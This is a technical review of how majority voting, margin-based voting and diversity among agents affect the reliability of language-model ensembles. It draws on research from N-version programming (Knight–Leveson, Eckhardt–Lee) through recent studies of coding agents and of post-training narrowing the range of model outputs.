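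Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, ran up to 30 copies of each of 13 open-weight models on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Going from two copies to 30 raised the accuracy of the most common answer by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The chance that at least one copy was right rose much more, from 34.3% with one copy to 54.4% with 30 on the GSM8K arithmetic problems. Many of the extra right answers were in the minority, so only an external check or a good judge could have picked them out.

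The same paper proves a limit on what voting among copies can gain on right/wrong outcomes. If p̄ is the model's average accuracy and r is the correlation of right/wrong outcomes between two copies, an unlimited vote changes accuracy by at most

2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − r).

A model that is right 90% of the time with r = 0.8 can gain at most 3.6 percentage points. The models' expected gains averaged only 11% to 21% of this limit, depending on the benchmark.

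These gains are smaller than the 18 points that self-consistency added for PaLM-540B, probably because of the prompt. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked for the answer first and the explanation afterwards, so most of the models could not reason their way to different answers. Two models reasoned first despite the instruction, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from 30 copies. The others changed by between −1.0 and +1.0 points. More random sampling did not make up for the lack of reasoning. In one model, it raised the chance that at least one copy would be right, but the copies also gave more varied wrong answers, and the vote was no more accurate.

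When models differ in ability, a majority vote can score lower than the strongest model alone. The best team of five that Fortuna and Bertalanič could assemble scored 83.2% by majority vote, 22 points above its average member but below its strongest member's 86.8%.

### Voting until one answer leads

A fixed number of votes costs as much on an easy case as on a hard one. An alternative is to keep drawing answers until one of them leads every other by a margin m. If each vote is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

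1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵐ).

If each vote is independently correct with probability p = 0.9 and voting stops once one answer leads by three, the result is wrong on 0.14% of cases after an average of 3.7 votes. Always taking the majority of five votes gives a wrong result on 0.86% of cases. The first method uses fewer votes on average because it stops early when the first votes agree.

Like a majority vote, this rule works only if p is above one half for the case being decided. If p is 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a margin of three and only 8% with a margin of six.

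### Tasks with many steps

Agents often work through long sequences of steps in which one wrong step spoils the result. If a task has 1,000 steps and an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, its chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Taking the majority answer of three independent agents at each step cuts the step error from 1% to 0.03% and raises the chance of success to 74%. Adding agents at each step until one answer leads by three votes would raise it to 99.9%.

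Suppose that on 0.1% of steps all the agents give the same wrong answer. The success rate on a 1,000-step task then cannot exceed 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, however many votes the engineer collects. This is an average over many tasks. A task that contains such a step fails every time, so rerunning it does not help.

The assumption that every step carries the same independent risk is doubtful. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell faster than linearly as tasks grew longer, and concluded that errors at different steps are positively correlated. It also claimed that this correlation makes failure exponentially more likely, which cannot be right, because the chance that at least one of T steps fails is at most T times the average step error, whatever the correlation. If the step error stays the same, clustering errors in a few attempts leaves more attempts free of errors. A rising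 error rate in the later steps would better explain a steep decline.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that most errors in long outputs come from a small number of key decisions. If so, voting can correct the output when samples go wrong at different decisions, but not when every sample fails because the model lacks a fact. They admit that they cannot tell in advance which kind of error a task will produce.

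#### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that step-by-step voting can complete more than a million steps of a suitable task without error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

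The system called GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, separately for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system drew replies until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or had the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. All the moves in the final solution were correct.

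The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy per vote, each extra vote of margin divides the step error by 99, so a task can be about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. A margin of three can therefore be enough for a million steps when single votes are nearly always right.

Several features of the task made this possible. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each step had one right answer, and a program could check whether two replies matched exactly. The error rate was low and stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. Because the right moves were known, the team could measure the error rate on a sample and set the margin before paying for the full run. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program solves the puzzle easily. They used the puzzle to test whether language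 models can follow instructions over a very long sequence.

Even here the errors were not fully independent. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence predicts, especially before the system discarded badly formatted replies. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both, but a sample of that size can easily miss a problem that affects a few steps in a million.

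One step needed 18 votes. The wrong replies among the samples the researchers published for that step treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one. They proposed the same illegal move but recorded different positions afterwards, so the system counted them as two different answers. If the errors had matched exactly, it might have been harder for the right answer to win the vote.

#### A short puzzle that voting cannot solve

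In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) applied the same margin of three to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two blocks of coloured pieces on a one-dimensional board. OpenAI's o4-mini solved it in 76% of runs with 11 pieces on each side, in 16% with 12 and in none with 13, although the 13-piece version takes only 195 moves.

The model was nearly perfect on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. It tended to drop a piece when it copied out a long row of identical ones, and adding votes on those steps made the wrong answer more likely to win. Success depended on whether a puzzle contained such a step, so larger puzzles were not always harder. With voting, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 100% of runs with 14 pieces a side, 0% with 15, 96% with 16 and 0% with 17. On the Towers of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini's error rate was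 at most 8% on every step, which explains why voting worked there.

These failures also show that a model can repeat an error across samples even when it has all the knowledge it needs. The prompt fully described the rules and the strategy, but the model failed at copying.

The LEAD method gets past some of the hard steps by having the model write out eight steps at a time when single-step votes disagree. The model starts from the current position and the one before, and LEAD takes a vote over what these longer answers imply for the current step. With 13 pieces, o4-mini's success rate rose from zero to 76%, but the method used nearly five times as many tokens.

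LEAD accepts a step immediately if all the single-step votes agree, but sometimes they agreed on a wrong answer. For GPT-5.2 with 17 pieces, this happened so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of votes from 17 to 70 so that enough disagreements would arise to trigger the longer procedure. Different models had trouble with different steps, which suggests that a mixed team might do better than copies of one model.

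#### The Six Sigma claim

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make much stronger claims in *The Six Sigma Agent* about ordinary business work, such as checking invoices and routing support tickets. They divide a workflow into small actions, give each action to several cheap models and take the most common answer. For models that err 5% of the time, they report an error rate of 0.11% with five agents and 3.4 errors per million with 13. The second figure is the target of Six Sigma, a quality-control method from manufacturing.

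According to the paper's appendix, the error figures come from the binomial formula, the same sum that gave 0.86% for five agents with a 10% error rate. The formula assumes that the agents err independently, so the figures do not test that assumption. For 13 agents, the formula in fact gives about one error per million. Confirming by observation a rate as low as 3.4 per million would take nearly 900,000 graded actions without a single error.

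Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors. Their model treats the agents as one on a share ρ of cases and as independent on the rest, so that the system's error rate is

ρp + (1 − ρ)P,

where P is the rate under independence. They put the correlation of right/wrong outcomes between different model families at about 0.08, far below the 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine judges. Yet even 0.08 gives an error rate of 0.4%, or 4,000 per million, which is more than a thousand times the advertised rate. The paper nevertheless concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99. This is an algebra mistake, because the expression it uses is one minus the correct limit. For 13 agents the correct limit is about 0.00005.

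The published algorithm can also stop too early. It starts with five agents and adds more only if no answer has at least 60% of the votes. On a two-way question, three wrong votes among the first five would therefore end the vote before the other eight agents ran. Even with independent errors, this would happen about 1,160 times per million. Voting may well make such workflows more reliable, but these calculations don't support expecting only a few errors per million.

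### Deciding whether to add agents

A trial on a few hundred graded cases can settle most of these choices. The engineer runs each candidate agent 10 or 20 times per case and records how often it is right and which wrong answer is most common. The engineer can then draw smaller groups from the stored answers to estimate how well a vote of any smaller size would have done. Fortuna and Bertalanič used this method to predict their own plurality results to within half a point on average.

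Running the same agent several times and taking a vote helps when its most common answer is right but it sometimes gives a wrong one. If most errors are of this kind, three to five runs will usually capture much of the gain, and running the agent until one answer leads by a set number of votes will capture it with fewer runs. Where the agent gives the same answer every time, one run is enough. Where its most common answer is wrong, more runs either don't help or make the result worse, and a different agent, the missing information or an external check would be more useful.

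A mixed team has to outperform its strongest member on cases that were not used to choose the team. If it does not, the engineer should run the strongest member alone or give it more weight. For screening decisions, the engineer should compare expected loss at the real κ, because a team that is only as accurate as its best member can still be worth running if it makes fewer of the more serious mistakes.

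For long tasks, the engineer needs these figures for each step, because an average error rate doesn't show which few steps determine whether a run succeeds. Checkers Jumping with 13 pieces has 195 steps, and o4-mini handles most of them almost perfectly, but a single step where it gives the wrong answer more often than the right one is enough to make nearly every run fail.

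## Building agents separately so that their faults differ

Voting helps most when agents fail on different cases, so engineers have long tried to make failures differ by building the members separately. They first tried this with ordinary programs. In N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen described in 1977, several teams write the same program from one specification without communicating. All the versions run on every input, and the system outputs the majority result. Avizienis and Chen hoped that teams working apart would make different mistakes, so that two versions would rarely fail on the same input.

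Early industrial systems often compared two programs instead of taking a vote among three. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions railway signals around Gothenburg that turned red whenever two separately written programs disagreed. Detecting a disagreement is enough for a railway because trains can stop safely.

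### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Nobody had properly tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a Pascal program for a simplified missile-defence system. Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging, and a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 output values for an input differed from those of a trusted reference program.

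Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656.

To test independence, the experimenters used each version's observed failure rate pᵢ. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum over all versions of pᵢP₀/(1 − pᵢ). Two or more versions therefore fail together with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁, which comes to about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many and 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

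Versions written thousands of kilometres apart still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved more than one version. In one shared fault, programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of the points was zero, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the code around it differed, but the first version failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson judged that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguous specification. They had already rewritten the specification to fix the ambiguities that an earlier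 experiment exposed.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the student programmers had followed no rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a proper process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment at UCLA, in which six versions had hardly any identical faults.

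Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a voter receives only the outputs. They added that their versions were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, but conceded that one of those experiments may have used unusually difficult inputs. The 64-page UCLA specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. The strongest evidence in the reply is a separate NASA-led study that used 20 versions and a development method close to the one the critics recommended. It also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

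The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failed whenever two versions were wrong, even if their wrong outputs differed. One critic objected that the system gives a wrong result only when the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no output has also failed, since otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. The right definition depends on the application. A railway can safely stop its trains when all three versions disagree, but an aircraft in flight may need an output.

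According to the reply, N-version programming still helped in the experiment, since three-version systems built from the 27 programs failed on average on 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for single versions. Knight and Leveson objected to engineers assuming independence in order to promise extreme reliability, such as one failure in a billion flight hours. The average is also a poor guide to any particular system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions.

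### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why versions fail together even if the teams share only the task. In their model, θ(x) is the proportion of all the versions a development process might produce that fail on case x, so it measures how difficult the case is.

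For one particular case, two separately developed versions are two independent draws from this population, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Cases arrive at random, so the overall probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all cases. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, and therefore

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E θ)² + Var θ.

The first term is the joint failure rate that independence predicts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard, which is when versions can fail independently. Versions can be strongly dependent when failures are rare but concentrated on a few cases.

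Suppose that 90% of cases are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 50%. The average error rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%, so independence would predict that two versions fail together on 0.059² = 0.35% of cases. The true figure is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%,

about seven times as high. A failure by the first version is a sign that the case is probably hard. Among cases on which the first version fails, 85% are hard ones, and the chance that the second version fails too rises from 5.9% to 43%.

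A majority vote among three versions does even worse relative to what would be expected if the versions failed independently, with a failure rate of 5.0% instead of 1.0%. The vote removes nearly all the errors on easy cases but none on the hard ones, where the majority is as likely to be wrong as a single version. Adding more versions cannot bring the failure rate below 5%.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how much variation in difficulty between cases could matter for very reliable software. They had no data on real difficulty, so they assumed a distribution in which a version fails on two cases in 10,000 on average and no case makes more than 10% of versions fail. If versions failed independently, five would reduce the failure probability below one in a billion, but with the assumed variation in difficulty it takes 17. In another of their examples, a few cases make most versions fail, and the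 failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises if more are added.

The result is an average over all the versions that a process could produce. Two particular versions may fail on entirely separate cases, so the formula does not replace measuring the actual versions. Littlewood and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could estimate θ for a real project, because that would require many separately written programs. Coding agents have largely removed this obstacle, since an engineer can have one agent write the same component 50 times and count how many versions fail each test.

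### Using different methods

The Eckhardt–Lee formula applies when all versions come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that come from different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Method A then has its own difficulty θ_A for each case, and method B has θ_B. Two versions, one from each method, fail together with probability

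E[θ_A θ_B] = E θ_A × E θ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. This happens when cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

In the example above, suppose method B also has an error rate of 50% on a tenth of the cases and 1% on the rest, but its hard cases are different ones. Each method still fails on 5.9% of cases, but they now fail together on only 0.11%, less than the 0.35% expected if their failures were independent.

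Negative covariance seems to be rare in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that the covariance was positive in data from the Knight–Leveson experiment and negative in data from another experiment, whose set-up they call rather contrived. But using different methods can help even when the covariance is positive. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, the joint failure rate of a mixed pair cannot exceed the average of the joint failure rates of an A pair and a B pair.

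That average may still be worse than using the better method twice. A method whose versions have a 50% chance of failing on every case has zero covariance with method A. But one version from each method would fail together on 2.95% of cases, compared with 2.5% for two A versions. A very different agent is therefore not worth adding if it is too weak.

The theory's advice is also clearer for systems that need only one correct version than for majority votes. If five versions come from three otherwise equal methods, and the system works when at least one version is right, spreading the versions evenly (AABBC) is better than concentrating them (AAABC). Littlewood and Miller found no such simple rule for two-out-of-three voting, where diversity can do harm. In ensemble A of the earlier four-case table, for example, the majority is wrong on three-quarters of the cases, while three copies of one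 agent would be wrong on only half.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the Knight–Leveson specification to coding agents. Each agent was a language model in a harness, the software that lets a model edit files and run commands. They built 23 agents from 23 models and five harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and had each agent write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the other 21 produced no program or one that crashed, and only four gave a wrong answer.

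On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. Most of those 115 come from one very poor version, which failed so often that it would overlap with others by chance. The excess is much larger within each of the three programming languages, where at least two versions failed together on 419 inputs, compared with an expected 3 to 24.

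The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program must compute the smallest circle that contains all three. Many programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5 and the circumcircle a radius of 13. A faulty program would wrongly report that these points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

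Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. The specification left some doubt about how to compare angles, which caused failures in versions written by one Gemini model, but it is hard to see the circle mistake as an ambiguity. Clearer wording can fix an ambiguity but may not correct a misconception that many models share.

#### How voting changed the distribution of failures

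Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three from the 48 versions and counted how often at least two members failed on the same input.

| | Single versions | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 48 | 17,296 |
| Never failed | 27 (56%) | 11,844 (68%) |
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Mean among those that failed at all | 886 | 416 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

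Voting cut the mean number of failures by two-thirds and the worst case by 96%. But 56% of the single versions already had no failures, and voting raised that share only to 68%. The groups that failed each had about 419 failures.

These figures fit together exactly if 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. A group of three then fails on those inputs whenever it contains at least two of the 18, which is true of 5,406 groups, all but 46 of those that ever failed. Voting therefore did little about the shared fault, lowering the chance of failure on those inputs from 37.5% for a random version to 31% for a random group of three. If more than half of the versions had contained the fault, voting would have made failure on those inputs more likely.

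Voting was far more effective against the worst version, which produced 56% of all the failures. The other two members of a group almost always outvoted it. Discarding that version would have reduced the mean from 387 to 173, so most of the improvement in the mean comes from outvoting one bad program.

However, an engineer might not know which program to discard. A version that fails on 10,469 inputs in a million has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests, while a version with only the circle mistake has a 92% chance. Littlewood and colleagues describe diversity as insurance against getting an unusually unreliable version, and the results for coding agents support that view.

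Comparing the same versions during testing could also help the engineer find faults. In 72% of the groups, some members have the circle mistake and others do not. Running such a group on enough random inputs would produce disagreements, and an engineer who investigated them could fix the fault. If the system only votes, some of these groups give the right answer and others the wrong one, and the fault stays in the code either way. In 816 groups all three members have the fault, so comparing them would not reveal it.

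Coding agents gained less from voting than the students had. Groups of three reduced the average failure rate by a factor of about 17 for the students' programs and about three for the agents'. In the original experiment, most shared failures involved only two to four of the 27 versions, whereas a single mistake affected more than a third of the agents' programs. The two sets of test inputs may differ, so the comparison is rough. Each combination of agent and language also produced just one program, and the models' training data may have included discussions of this famous problem.

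### Which differences matter most

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and combined the rest by majority vote.

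They measured what share of the possible benefit each vote achieved. The possible benefit is the reliability the vote would have if failures were independent, minus the average reliability of the members. The actual benefit is the vote's real reliability minus the same average. The actual benefit divided by the possible benefit is 1 when the vote is as reliable as it would be with independent failures, and 0 when it is only as reliable as its members are on average.

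Overall, groups of three achieved 0.43 of the possible benefit and groups of five achieved 0.44. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were only 0.27 and 0.24. For groups of three, the researchers compared the effect of varying the model, the language and the prompt:

| What the engineer varies | All members the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
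| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most. For all twelve models, adding other models helped more than adding copies of the same one. Changing the prompt, even to request an unusual solution, made almost no difference. Groups that used a single language or prompt still scored well above the single-model score because they could mix models.

Ron and colleagues' results suggest that changing the model or the language gives only limited protection. Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 65% of those from the same harness failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different harnesses. Changing the programming language reduced the share from 63% to 55%, but a misunderstanding of geometry can cause the same error in any language.

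Nogueira and colleagues also found that programs can fail on different inputs for the same reason. They read about 650 partly correct programs from 15 of the problems. In one problem about connected regions on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them had the same basic flaw of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Tests that exposed only some of the patterns would have made these programs look more independent than they were.

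On boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average score for joint failures rose from 2.04 to 3.39 standard deviations above independence. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more alike on difficult inputs. However, part of the increase reflects the number of tests, because the score grows with that number and there were about twice as many boundary tests as ordinary ones.

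Neither study varied the training data, and engineers who use commercial models usually cannot vary it. Tieman and Markou suspect that models are so alike partly because their makers use similar data, architectures and training methods, but they did not test this. If they are right, buying models from several companies gives less diversity than engineers might expect from the number of companies.

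The specification is another possible source of shared faults, and engineers can vary it too. Researchers at UCLA gave programmers specifications in three different notations. But as Knight and Leveson pointed out, one person had written all three, so they differed only in form. Having different people write the specifications would better guard against a misreading of what the user wants.

### Choosing members for diversity

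*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that if agents' errors are independent and each agent is right more often than not, the best team of a given size consists of the most accurate agents. When errors are correlated, a slightly weaker agent may contribute more than a more accurate one because it fails on different cases.

The paper proposes choosing models one at a time, starting with the most accurate and then repeatedly adding the one whose answers provide the most information about the correct answer beyond what the already chosen models provide. The researchers tested this method on medical questions they had converted to a yes-or-no format. Five models chosen this way had a combined error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The most accurate models came mostly from OpenAI, while the chosen team also included Qwen, Kimi and Gemini models.

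A method that put more emphasis on avoiding similar answers did worse than either. It soon added models that were right on only 66% or 67% of questions, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. On a test of film reviews, the correlation between the models' underlying scores averaged 0.90. With so little diversity, careful selection brought only small gains.

The step-by-step method needs thousands of graded cases. It also becomes less reliable as models are added, because the rule that combines their answers must learn what each pattern of yes and no answers means. Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns, many of which never appear in the data, and using all twelve gave worse results than using five.

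Tieman and Markou compare how models write, without needing graded answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' responses together. Responses with similar structure compress better together. To remove the effects of length and character frequency, they compared the result with that for shuffled versions of the same responses. Pairs of models that differed more on this measure were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy and for differences in what their responses meant.

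They then scored all 501,942 possible teams of five and took the 200 most diverse. Under majority voting, these teams gave 11.4 wrong and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 correct for randomly chosen teams of similar ability. A team gives no answer when no option gets three votes, which happened slightly more often with the diverse teams. About two-thirds of the drop in wrong answers was therefore matched by a rise in correct answers, and the rest by a rise in unanswered questions.

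When the researchers required four of the five models to agree, diverse teams left more questions unanswered than less diverse teams but were no more accurate on those they answered. At that threshold, the engineer could reduce wrong answers just as much by having a less diverse team answer fewer questions.

These comparisons are between teams of similar ability, so they do not show that a diverse team is better than its strongest member. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, and groups of five programs from this pair achieved 0.69 of the possible benefit, the highest of any pair. The most reliable pair was GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, whose votes were right 97% of the time, but GPT-OSS alone was right 98% of the time.

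## Making agents explore different solutions

Agents in an ensemble can also fail together because they all start a task the same way. Exploration diversity means agents try different actions, plans or hypotheses, so that they don't all fail because of the same bad early choice. Copies of a single model can explore differently, but separately built models often have an advantage in doing so.

Engineers make agents explore differently either so that at least one finds a solution or so that most avoid a common dead end. Suppose that each agent has a 60% chance of starting a task with a step that leads to a particular wrong answer, and that every other first step leads to the right one. If five agents choose independently, all five take the bad step on only 7.8% of tasks (0.6⁵). At least one agent therefore has the right answer on the other 92%, which is useful if the engineer can test the answers.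 But a majority vote is wrong on 68% of tasks, as in the earlier example. If the engineer instead allowed no more than two agents to start the same way, the majority would be right every time without any testing, but only because all the other first steps work.

The gap between reaching a right answer and recognising it can be very large. In *Adapter Thickets*, Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026) drew 160 answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, for each problem in five sets of mathematics and logic problems. On average, at least one answer was right for 89.6% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 51.3%. Some of the rare right answers were probably lucky guesses.

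### Training agents to differ

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding good outcomes, used ensembles for exploration long before language-model agents. In bootstrapped DQN, which Ian Osband and colleagues introduced in 2016, a game-playing agent has several estimates of how good each move is. The estimates start from different random values and can learn from different samples of the data. The agent follows one estimate for a whole game, so it pursues a consistent line of play instead of making scattered random moves.

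Other methods reward differences within a population. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, sorts solutions by type of behaviour and keeps the best of each type, so a mediocre solution survives if no better one behaves the same way.

Later methods apply versions of both ideas to language models, but many ensembles now sample one model repeatedly instead. How much those samples differ depends on how the developer trained the model.

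### Whether post-training narrows the range of solutions

Developers often finish a language model's training with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can reduce variety. Every correct solution earns the same reward, so a solution the model already produces slightly more often gets reinforced more often, and the rarer ones gradually disappear. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on tasks with several valid solutions, such as colouring a graph, the variety of its correct solutions fell in 14 of 15 comparisons.

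*BODHI* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning explored fewer meaningfully different lines of reasoning than counterparts trained to imitate another model's solutions.

Frontier models also repeat themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was right every time, but two attempts at the same problem gave the same colouring 95% of the time. Repetition doesn't harm a vote when the repeated answers are right, but *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced variety even more on questions the model had not solved.

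Williams and colleagues directly tested the effect on voting. They trained four models on 2,000 mathematics problems and compared votes over 160 answers before and after training. They also divided the same problems among up to 16 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged model, and combined the adapters' answers by vote.

| Model | Gain in single-answer accuracy from full training | Vote before training | Vote after full training | Vote of 16 adapters |
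|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.3 points | 51.3% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.0 point | 63.8% | 59.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.7 points | 69.5% | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7 points | 55.6% | 51.5% | 57.0% |

Full training made single answers more accurate for all four models but made the combined vote less accurate for three of them. As the Llama model trained, the correlation between voters in whether each was right rose from 0.28 to 0.46. With 16 votes, the fully trained models did about as well as the originals on average, but with 160 votes they did 2.6 points worse.

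Dividing the training problems protected the vote's accuracy but weakened the individual adapters. On the two models that gained most from training, each of the 16 adapters kept only 63% to 70% of the gain in single-answer accuracy. Stopping a single adapter's training early sometimes worked even better. On Llama, one adapter's vote reached 58.5% a quarter of the way through training, higher than the vote of any group of adapters. But the best stopping point differed between models, and on two of them no stage of training beat the original model's vote.

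d'Aliberti and colleagues instead store one example of each different correct solution that the model finds and train on all of them equally, much as MAP-Elites keeps one solution of each type. In small models this increased both accuracy and variety. It can only preserve solutions that the model has already found.

#### Evidence against a general narrowing

Some of the apparent loss of variety is a loss of errors. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning reduced the number of different answers in 32 samples by 1.3 per problem, mostly because the model made fewer mistakes. The paper also cites a study of two larger models in which the same training algorithm made word choice more random. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced three versions of the Olmo 3 model and found that on some tasks nearly all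 the lost variety consisted of errors, while on others the correct answers had become more alike. The training data influenced how much variety disappeared and at which stage.

Counting only valid outputs can reverse the conclusion. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that models produced a wider variety of valid outputs after post-training because they produced many more valid outputs, even though those outputs repeated one another more often.

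Training for too long may also cause narrowing. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), extending training from 5 to 20 passes over the data raised single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Other training sequences avoid most of this loss of variety. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, compared stages of the OLMo-3 7B model, which was trained on example solutions, then on preferences between answers, and then with reinforcement learning. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 44.7% to 61.3% over the later stages, while the variety of its first calculations hardly changed. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always narrow the range of a model's solutions, though it often does. An engineer who switches to a more heavily trained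 model should retest voting with that model.

### What identical wrong answers have in common

A vote is safer when the wrong answers differ from one another, and their variety also gives a clue to what the model can still learn. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers per problem from Qwen3-8B in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*. They defined error diversity as the number of different wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers. If 20 answers are wrong and take five different values, the error diversity is 0.25.

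After reinforcement learning, accuracy was more likely to have risen on problems where the model's errors were more diverse. It rose on about 80% of the problems in the quarter with the most diverse errors. The diversity measure tends to give higher scores to problems with few errors, since a single wrong answer always scores 1. But the same trend appeared among problems that the model had got wrong all 32 times, where that bias cannot arise.

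Identical wrong answers usually came from the same flaw in reasoning. For example, one competition problem asked for the sum of all the radii at which a circle touches a parabola. The radii are 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. Nine of the 32 solutions kept only the radius of 9, and four kept only the radius of 41. Six others found one radius, counted it as both positive and negative, and got a sum of 0.

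Liu and colleagues had another language model judge whether pairs of wrong solutions to 127 problems shared a basic error. On 94% of the problems, the judge found a shared error more often when the two solutions had the same wrong answer than when their answers differed. The matching answers may have influenced the judge, but solutions with matching answers were also more similar in wording. Nine votes for the same wrong answer are therefore more likely to come from one repeated mistake than from nine different ones.

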